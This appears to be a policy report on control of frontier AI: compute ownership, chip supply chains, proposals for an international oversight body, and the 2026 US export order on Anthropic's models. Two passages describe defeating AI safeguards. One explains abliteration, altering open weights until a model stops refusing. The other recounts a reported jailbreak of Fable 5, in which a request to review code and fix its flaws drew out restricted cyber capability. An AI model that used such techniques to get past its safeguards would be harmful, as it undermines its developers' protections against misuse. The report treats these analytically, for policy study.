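# Who Controls Frontier AI: Companies, States and Others, and What This Means for International Oversight

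## What counts as a frontier capability, and what it means to control one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. A few private companies, most of them American, build these systems and run them in data centres that they or their suppliers own. On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, proposed that UN member states work towards an international institution that could set standards for such systems and help with verification. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

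The signatories of a treaty founding such an institution would be states. Most states have no frontier developer, meaning an organisation that trains models at or near the frontier. The few that do would be making promises about files and machines that belong to someone else. The value of such a promise depends on what the signatory controls, and several parties can each control a different part of the same AI system.

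### What the capability consists of

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes frontier models as the most advanced ones "currently available", so which models count changes over time. That wording is a little too narrow for oversight, because developers sometimes withhold their strongest models. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute think tank, recounts that in April 2026 the American developer Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. A rule that applied only to products on general sale would not have covered it.

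The line between frontier models and others also moves quickly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A model can drop out of the frontier category and still be as able to do harm as when it was released.

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a much shorter program that combines them with the user's input. Training sets the weights. Chips process an enormous quantity of text, code and images, and at each step the program predicts the next fragment, compares its prediction with the real one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further on tasks with checkable results and on examples of requests it should refuse. The finished weights are stored in a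 file. To run the model, an operator loads that file into the memory of a set of chips, which compute the answer one fragment at a time.

AI compute is the processing power of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Chips differ in power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak processing power of a single H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. A newer chip with twice that peak counts as two. An H100 can carry out roughly a thousand trillion operations a second at the precision common in training, though no one reaches that peak in practice.

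Training a hypothetical model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion fragments of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, using the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each fragment. One H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need about 9,500 years to do this, and 50,000 of them would need about ten weeks. The finished weights, at one byte each, would fill one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running one copy of the model would take at least thirteen of them.

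Weights and chips therefore give their holders different capabilities. Someone who obtains the weights doesn't need the ten weeks and 50,000 chips it took to train the model, and can run it on a small scale with equipment that a university or mid-sized firm could buy. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies at once as autonomous agents, still requires tens of thousands of chips and the electricity and money to run them. Someone with a great many chips but no weights may be able to train a frontier model, but doesn't have one yet.

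Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall the copies. It also cannot count on its safeguards surviving, because anyone who has the weights can alter them until the model stops refusing requests, a technique called abliteration.

The remaining ingredients are data and engineering knowledge. This knowledge includes which data to mix in what proportion and how to keep tens of thousands of chips working on one calculation without the run failing. It moves with the people who have it and is probably the hardest ingredient for an outsider to measure. Chips are the easiest to measure because they are physical objects that someone makes and ships. Ho and colleagues treat "models, compute, data and other ingredients" as inputs that an international body might one day manage or monitor.

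A developer's restrictions also affect what users can get out of a model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fried describes Fable 5 as a public variant of the more powerful Mythos 5, with tighter limits on offensive cyber work. Customers with access only to Fable 5 therefore had less offensive cyber capability than Anthropic did.

### Owning, using, directing and inspecting

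Ownership is the plainest form of control. Anthropic owns the weights of Mythos 5, so it decides whether to release the model, to whom, at what price and with what safeguards. It can also retrain or delete the model.

A party can use a model without owning any of it. Even the US military, with all its resources, could use Anthropic's models only on the company's terms. In July 2025, Fried writes, Anthropic became the first frontier company authorised to deploy its models on classified US government networks, and the Pentagon accepted contract terms that restricted their use for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused.

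Directing means being able to give the owner orders and enforce them. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national anywhere in the world, including the company's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no technical way to sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that they stayed off for several weeks. The government held neither the weights nor the data centres, but its legal authority over a company on its own soil was enough to take two of the world's strongest models out of use within a day.

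Inspection is the ability to find out what a model can do and how its developer handles it, by testing the model, reading records or visiting the site. Days after the order to Anthropic, the Trump administration asked another American developer, OpenAI, to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, and federal agencies ran security evaluations while only a group of approved partners had access. How much an inspector can see varies widely. A tester who only sends questions to a finished model through the customer interface is doing a limited form of inspection, and learns nothing about models still in training.

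Four different parties can hold these four kinds of control over one model. The example here is Fable 5 as of June 2026, in which the cloud provider and the evaluator are types of organisation rather than specific ones.

| Party | What it holds | What it does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the developer | Ownership of the weights; the terms of access | The power to keep selling against a US government order |
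| A cloud provider that hosts the model | The chips underneath; use of the model, which it can sell on to its own customers | The right to retrain the model or publish its weights |
| The United States, the home state | The legal power to direct Anthropic | The weights, and the staff who know how to build the next model |
| An outside evaluator | Inspection, as far as Anthropic allows it | Any power to stop a release |

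A developer's home state is the country where it is based and whose law therefore governs it. For Fable 5, that is only the United States. Every other government could at most use the model, and lost that access when the American order took effect.

A government can use one form of control to gain another. Washington lifted its restrictions after a few weeks, reportedly once Anthropic had agreed to strengthen safeguards and give the US government access to future frontier models before their public release. If Fried's account is right, the government used its power to direct in order to gain a power to inspect. Developers can also grant inspection voluntarily. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, undertook to support evaluation of their models by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate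 to the risk". That wording leaves developers considerable discretion over when to give evaluators access.

### What an international body might do

An oversight body is an international institution that sets standards for frontier AI, checks compliance, or both. The proposals in circulation go wider. Ho and colleagues list eight functions and group them into four model institutions:

- A commission would assess the science and try to build agreement on the risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
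- A governance organisation would set safety standards, help states to apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The precedents are the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization.
- A public-private partnership would develop or acquire frontier systems and spread access to them, on the pattern of the vaccine alliance Gavi.
- A joint safety project would give leading researchers compute and models to work on, much as the physics laboratory CERN gives physicists an accelerator.

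These tasks call for different kinds of control. A scientific panel can do much of its work with published research and whatever developers choose to tell it. Standards need governments willing to turn them into law. Verification, which means an outside party checking that an agreed rule is being kept, needs inspection. To develop AI jointly, a body needs its own chips and weights. Ho and colleagues think even the safety project might fail, because developers may not give its researchers access to their best models.

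The debate over whether one institution should do all this goes back to at least 2023, when three founders of OpenAI suggested a body like the IAEA for superintelligence. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) said the search for a single institution was fading. It expected a "regime complex" instead, a patchwork of overlapping bodies, some open only to states and others with companies as formal members. Governments have since set up roughly what it forecast, but people are still asking for a single body. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist have called for an international organisation able to coordinate action that includes "slowing frontier development when needed". On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for a body to set containment standards for AI systems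 with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious security incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a series of meetings between scientists, proposes a more gradual approach, in which the body would first get states to adopt model registration, disclosure and tripwires (warning levels fixed in advance), and would take up verification later.

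As of December 2026, no international body has the power to verify what frontier developers do. Several bodies and texts come near the subject:

- The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a brief on loss of human control in September. Its work is assessment. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was at that point still urging states to "explore" an institution that could enable verification, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) shows.
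- Twenty-nine states signed an agreement on 16 July to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, as Stan reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The aims that Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) takes from the agreement are cooperation, global governance and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Inspection is not among them.
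- The Finnish and Norwegian initiative, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), had 22 leaders behind it at the start. It is not binding and creates no agency, Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes.
- The nine governments and nine companies that signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November left oversight with "competent national authorities" and agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).
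- A UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI on 25 November by 79 votes to 57. It would affirm the UN's role as a place to discuss non-military AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The full General Assembly was due to consider it in December, and its adoption would not create an inspectorate.

The European Union is a partial exception because its AI Act binds companies directly and carries fines, but the Act reaches developers only through their business in the EU. A mandate would also not be enough without ways to verify compliance. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) surveyed available verification methods in November and found that they vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

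### Why the signature of a state is not enough

A treaty binds the states that agree to it. As a rule, it places no duties on companies, which cannot become parties. Suppose a treaty required independent testing of every frontier model before release. Anthropic would have no duty under it at home until the United States joined and American law made testing compulsory, however many other states joined. Companies can sign political declarations alongside governments, as they did in Paris, but courts cannot enforce them.

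Nuclear technology is the usual model for AI oversight, but governments themselves held the dangerous capability between 1945 and 1957, when the IAEA was founded. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested weapons by 1952, each through a state programme. American firms such as DuPont and General Electric ran plants under government contract, but the government owned the fissile material under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Atomic Development Authority, an international body that diplomats proposed after the war but never founded, would have taken over assets that states already owned or could readily claim. With AI, "the main drivers of development are private, often transnational, parties", as Pope Leo XIV wrote in a May 2026 encyclical that Fried quotes. A government negotiating over frontier AI today must therefore usually first obtain a company's cooperation or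 compel it, whereas a government negotiating over plutonium in 1946 could hand over its own stock.

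## Companies own most of the computing power and the strongest models

In 2019, governments and universities owned most of the large computers suited to training AI. The strongest was Summit, a machine for scientific research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025, the strongest known system was Colossus in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion, and more than 50 times Summit's performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured how far ownership moved from the public sector to companies over this period.

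### How companies overtook governments

Pilz and colleagues compiled a list of about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Each system had to be on one campus, contain chips that speed up AI work and have at least 1 per cent of the performance of the strongest system at the time. They found the systems through web searches, company announcements and existing lists of supercomputers, and looked up each system's owner, location and chips.

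Companies owned less than 40 per cent of the capacity in this dataset in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025. The public share fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent, and the rest belongs to projects with mixed ownership or substantial government funding. The performance of the leading public systems still rose 1.9-fold a year, but that of the leading company systems rose 2.7-fold. Over six years, those rates compound to roughly 47-fold and 390-fold. The strongest public system in 2025, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus.

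Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI and now maintains the dataset, also calculated growth for all the systems in each sector combined. The rates were 2.7-fold a year for companies and 1.8-fold for the public sector, almost the same as for the largest systems alone. The companies' lead therefore doesn't depend on a few record-breaking sites.

The data's main weakness is its coverage, which Pilz and colleagues estimate at only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. They still trust the shift towards private ownership because it is so large. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing systems are probably private, and the true private share may be higher than 80 per cent. However, a government can also use machines it doesn't own by renting time on them through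 a company's cloud service.

### Who owns the chips now

Counting chips as they are sold gives a fuller picture than searching for data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that goes back to 2022, uses financial reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns those chips to their buyers.

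Five American hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres, own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of it in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had the equivalent of about five million H100s, a quarter of the world total, mostly in TPUs, which it designs itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

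Everyone else owns about a quarter of the total. Epoch AI thinks the most important group among them is probably the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, of which CoreWeave is the largest. Other owners include xAI, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. Government-backed computing projects outside the United States accounted for around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of these projects.

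The ownership series stops at the end of 2025, because Epoch AI had not finalised its figures for the next quarter when it calculated the shares. This gap matters because the industry is growing quickly. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025, and quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. If sales kept growing at that rate through 2026, around 60 per cent of the AI compute in existence at the end of that year was sold after the period the ownership figures cover. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to two million H100s, or two-fifths of the AI compute Google owned at the end of 2025. Some of these TPUs may have gone to Anthropic, which planned to buy a large number that year.

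Epoch AI's figures are estimates and sometimes contain mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch cut its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or roughly 5 per cent, after finding that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. It also defines ownership informally. A data centre it lists under a technology company may belong partly to outside investors or be security for a loan. Neither problem is likely to change the finding that a handful of American companies own most of the chips.

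The ownership figures do not show which country the chips are in. American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, and the host country has some legal power over those buildings. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are as well as who owns them.

### Why estimates of China's share differ

China's share was about 15 per cent in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues and just over 5 per cent in Epoch's ownership estimates, though the two figures measure different things.

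Pilz and colleagues counted publicly described large systems located in China. Epoch counted chips sold through official channels to companies based in mainland China, whether or not those chips went into a large system. The older dataset, from Pilz and colleagues, is a small sample, so one additional system can noticeably change a country's share. They weren't sure whether the Chinese share had really risen to about 40 per cent in early 2022 or only appeared to because coverage was thin.

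The 15 per cent figure also depends on the unit of measurement. It refers to calculations with 16-bit numbers, but many newer chips work faster with shorter, 8-bit numbers, and Epoch's H100-equivalents use that higher speed where a chip has it. Pilz and colleagues also give totals in H100-equivalents: 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. On those figures, China had about 11 per cent of the combined total.

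The figures also have different dates. The older one is for March 2025 and the newer one is for the end of that year. Between those dates, American companies bought chips rapidly, while the US government tightened its export controls by requiring a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules.

Epoch's 5 per cent also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates these in two ways. The first method adds up the chips allegedly diverted from the legal supply chain, according to indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. In the largest case, American prosecutors indicted employees of the server maker Supermicro for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles.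 Combined, the two methods give a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimated range for chips smuggled into China is wide, mainly because nobody knows what proportion of smuggling is detected. At the upper end, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute. At the median, they would make up about a third, and including them would raise China's share of the world total to 8 or 9 per cent.

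Newer estimates use customs records to work out where chips end up. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips.

| What the figure counts | Period | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly known large systems in China, at 16-bit precision (Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | About 15% |
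| The same systems in H100-equivalents, as a share of the US, China and EU total (calculated from Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | About 11% |
| Chips sold to Chinese companies through official channels (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| The same, plus the median estimate of smuggled chips (calculated from Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | 8–9% |
| Chips that ended up in China, from customs and production data (Epoch AI) | Since 2022 | About 10% |

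The ownership and smuggling estimates also exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, which American rules generally permit. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch's separate data on computing clusters, treat their figure for China as a lower bound because so little is known about China's infrastructure. China probably controls between a twentieth and a seventh of the world's AI compute. It ranks second on each of these measures, and the United States has at least five times as much.

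### Owning chips and using them

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they depend on and instead rent them from cloud companies, some of which are also their competitors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much compute five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025.

The figure for OpenAI is the firmest because the company disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch converted power into a number of chips. An H100, with its server and the equipment around it, draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, draws about 2,090 watts and counts as roughly two and a half H100s. Epoch assumed that OpenAI's mix of chip generations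 matched Nvidia's sales, with some delay for installation. This gave 1.74 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.64 million calculated separately from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025.

To turn this into a share of the world's AI compute, one has to know how many chips were actually running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) works with two delays:

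- If chips take one quarter to enter service, about 16 million were in operation. OpenAI's 1.7 million is then 11 per cent of the total.
- If they take two quarters, about 12 million were in operation, and OpenAI's share is 14 per cent.

Given Epoch's range for OpenAI, the share could be from 8 to 18 per cent. The estimates for the other four developers are less certain, particularly for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose parent companies also use chips for advertising, recommendations and other business.

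| Developer | H100-equivalents used, end of 2025 (median) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent |
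| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its parent, SpaceX |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of the world's operating compute with the shorter installation delay and 51 per cent with the longer one. In May, Epoch judged that the five developers probably used less than half of the total. The September figures are consistent with this, though only just if installation is slow. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) so far covers only American developers, so the table excludes Chinese developers' compute.

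Much of the remaining compute runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, recommendation systems, and software for biology, robotics and image generation. An agreement that bound only the five developers would leave about half of the world's AI compute outside it. Most of that compute is unrelated to frontier AI today, but some of its owners could presumably rent it to a developer who wanted to avoid the agreement.

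The leading developers' share of the world's computing power will probably grow. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In an example from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the total between them, and their computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent in five. Both rates can't continue much longer after that, because the two companies would soon have all the computing power there is. Developers' growth would then depend on how fast the industry can make chips, and spending on chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

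AI companies have money for the next stage of development. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 total. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Some of that money goes to rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the original Memphis data centre, and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the site's owner and Anthropic as its user. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google, which rents capacity to Anthropic. An inspector at Colossus 1 would need SpaceXAI to grant access and Anthropic to explain what the chips were doing.

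### The few firms that make the chips

Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated than chip ownership. Chips from the five designers whose sales Epoch tracks provide the large majority of the world's AI compute. Four of the five are American, and those four rely on other companies to make and assemble the parts.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes three main steps in making an AI chip. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the logic wafers, silicon discs that carry the circuits for calculations. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory, which stores a model's weights near those circuits and supplies them fast enough to avoid leaving the chip idle. TSMC then mounts logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process known as advanced packaging. Because every chip needs all three steps, a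 shortage at any one of them limits how many chips can be made.

| Step | Suppliers | Share of supply that the four American designers took |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC | About 11% in 2024 and 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all in the second half of 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Nearly all in late 2024; about 80–85% by late 2025 |

The figure for wafers is low because many other products, such as phones and personal computers, also need them. Nvidia and the others can get more wafers by outbidding the makers of those products. They can't do the same for memory, which Epoch expects to remain the bottleneck through 2027. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

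Memory is also where American export controls have hit China hardest. In December 2024 Samsung shipped an estimated seven million units of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers. New US controls then closed that market to Samsung, even though it is Korean. Huawei, which has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, can design its own chips but needs memory for them. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory the share could be around 1 per cent by 2028.

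Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, which puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2 per cent of US output. The two figures are compatible because the second compares Huawei with the whole American industry, not just Nvidia. Both cover only new production, so they understate what China already has. Still, they suggest that China is unlikely to close the gap in chips soon unless the controls loosen. In the spring of 2026, Nvidia was preparing to export its more advanced H200 to China.

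The supply chain makes more states relevant to international oversight. None of the five developers with the most compute is based in Taiwan or South Korea, but all five need chips and memory from there to keep expanding for long. An oversight body could also use delivery records from Taiwanese and South Korean factories to begin counting chips.

### Who leads in models, and who may use them

Having the most chips doesn't guarantee having the best model. Google DeepMind used about as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but in May 2026 Epoch judged that Google DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software largely on its own. Meta was spending heavily and still trying to catch up. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were also the ones that led the US government to intervene in June.

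The leading companies' relative positions can change within a year or two. Epoch's estimates imply that Anthropic had a little over half as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2024 and about two-thirds as much a year later, and Anthropic's spending on compute has since been growing faster than OpenAI's. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Since August 2024, the largest data centre has at different times been one belonging to Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft or Meta, and the size of the largest has doubled every seven months. A treaty annex that named developers would soon need revising, and one that fixed a level of computing power would need revising about as soon.

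Chinese developers' models are closer to the frontier than their share of chips would suggest, at least in finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, which Epoch tested in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The test measured only this skill and does not cover any stronger models that Chinese companies may have kept private. The commercial gap is far wider. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which limits what they can spend on the next generation of models.

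Europe has much less computing power than the United States. Pilz and colleagues found 50,000 H100-equivalents in the European Union, about one-seventeenth of the American total. The largest European project in Epoch's list of future sites is a one-gigawatt campus in France, expected in 2028, which would hold around 500,000 chips and count the French developer Mistral among its users. OpenAI was already using nearly two gigawatts at the end of 2025.

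Because customers never hold a copy of the weights, leading companies can reserve their strongest models for users they choose. Anthropic, for example, gave the public Fable 5 but not the full Mythos 5. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's trusted-access programmes give selected organisations capabilities that the general public does not get. This is partly protective, since a model that finds security flaws is most useful to defenders if they have it before attackers do. But private companies choose the organisations, and a bank or software firm they select may have a stronger cyber capability than the government of the country where it is based.

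Developers share control over access to their models with cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and Epoch estimates that these sales brought in 20 to 25 per cent of the revenue from running those models in 2025. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models. Epoch notes that a developer may lack operational control over the chips that serve these customers. A restriction on who may use a model therefore works only if every platform that hosts the model applies it.

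Outsiders can count some of the chips, but they know much less about what developers do with them. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training rather than serving customers. If that split also held at the end of the year, research and training used about 870,000 H100-equivalents. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of models it released. Any unreleased models from that work don't appear in usage figures or public rankings, which is a problem for inspectors as well as analysts.

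Epoch archives job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic daily, but these show whom the companies want to hire rather than what their current staff can do. When Meta set out to catch up in 2025, it already owned more chips than OpenAI rented. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, focused on hiring researchers instead, offering enormous pay packages and recruiting some of them personally.

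## How the US government directs models it does not own

The US government owns none of the leading commercial models and few of the chips that run them. It influences the models through the law, its purchases and requests that companies find hard to refuse. In 2026 the Trump administration used all three on American developers. Only two of its measures had legal force, an export order and a ban on a military supplier, and both applied to Anthropic.

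### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The company had released both models three days earlier. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and said the requirement would last until further notice, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, which The Straits Times published as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

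The rule reached foreigners living in the United States because American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Anthropic could not tell its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models that night and left its others available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed ways to check users' nationality.

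Lutnick gave no reason for the order but cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence work. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the decision to a jailbreak that a researcher at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main business partners, reported in Fable 5. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to do what its safeguards normally prevent. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the report to officials.

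Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was trivial. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

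Anthropic was more worried about universal jailbreaks, which would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped it test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. It relied on monitoring to catch successful attacks, and kept customers' data for 30 days to help. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything new.

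Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government published no evidence that outsiders could use to check the company's account. Officials could also reasonably have held Fable 5 to a stricter standard than other models. GPT-5.5 may find the same simple bugs, but a full bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public cyber capabilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected customers. Nothing officials disclosed suggests that they had found such a bypass.

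The two sides took eighteen days to settle the matter. Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that listed trusted partners could use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The partners included major American firms and government agencies, so the original order had probably cut off some of the users the government most wanted to have the model. This second letter did not restore access to Fable 5, as Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) notes. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day.

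Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Congress has never passed a law requiring federal approval for a new AI model, but the export licence served the same purpose for two and a half weeks.

It is uncertain whether export law extends that far. The Commerce Department acts under the Export Administration Regulations, which rest on a 2018 statute and give it wide discretion over technology with both civilian and military uses. Reddie points out that export controls regulate goods, software and technical information that cross a border, whereas the weights of American frontier models stay in the United States and foreign customers use them through cloud services. A foreign user of Fable 5 sent text to a data centre and got text back. Some of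 those answers might count as controlled technical information, but a translated letter or a recipe would not, and Lutnick's order covered every answer. Anthropic complied within hours and the department withdrew the order within three weeks, so the legal question remains open.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and wants a statute to set out the procedure. It complained that this order was neither transparent nor based on technical facts.

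The order was very fast, but it came after the release and covered only two named models from one company. It also worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights to itself.

### Voluntary testing and the request to OpenAI

Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed a much gentler measure, Executive Order 14409. It directs federal agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also provides for a voluntary framework under which developers of frontier models can deal with the government before releasing them, according to OODA Loop's *White House Issues Executive Order Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*.

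*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a summary by the government IT supplier Carahsoft, adds that the order rules out any new mandatory licence or clearance for developing or releasing AI models. If so, Lutnick's letter did not formally break that promise, because he used an existing licensing power. The practical effect on Anthropic was probably much the same as that of a new licence.

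The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but would not say whether it planned to publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them. Companies outside the briefing had to decide whether to join a scheme they could not read. In September a coalition of groups asked for the framework's release, arguing in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed it to write its own rules and that the public should be able to oversee how the government reviews models. Testing under the executive order was still voluntary in mid-November, when Lutnick and other senior officials discussed it at the White House.

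A voluntary arrangement can still be hard to refuse. When the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, chief executive Sam Altman objected, but the company complied. Officials did not need a statute to make the request, and OpenAI had no formal decision to challenge in court. A competitor had also just lost its two best models in one evening, which probably influenced OpenAI's decision to comply.

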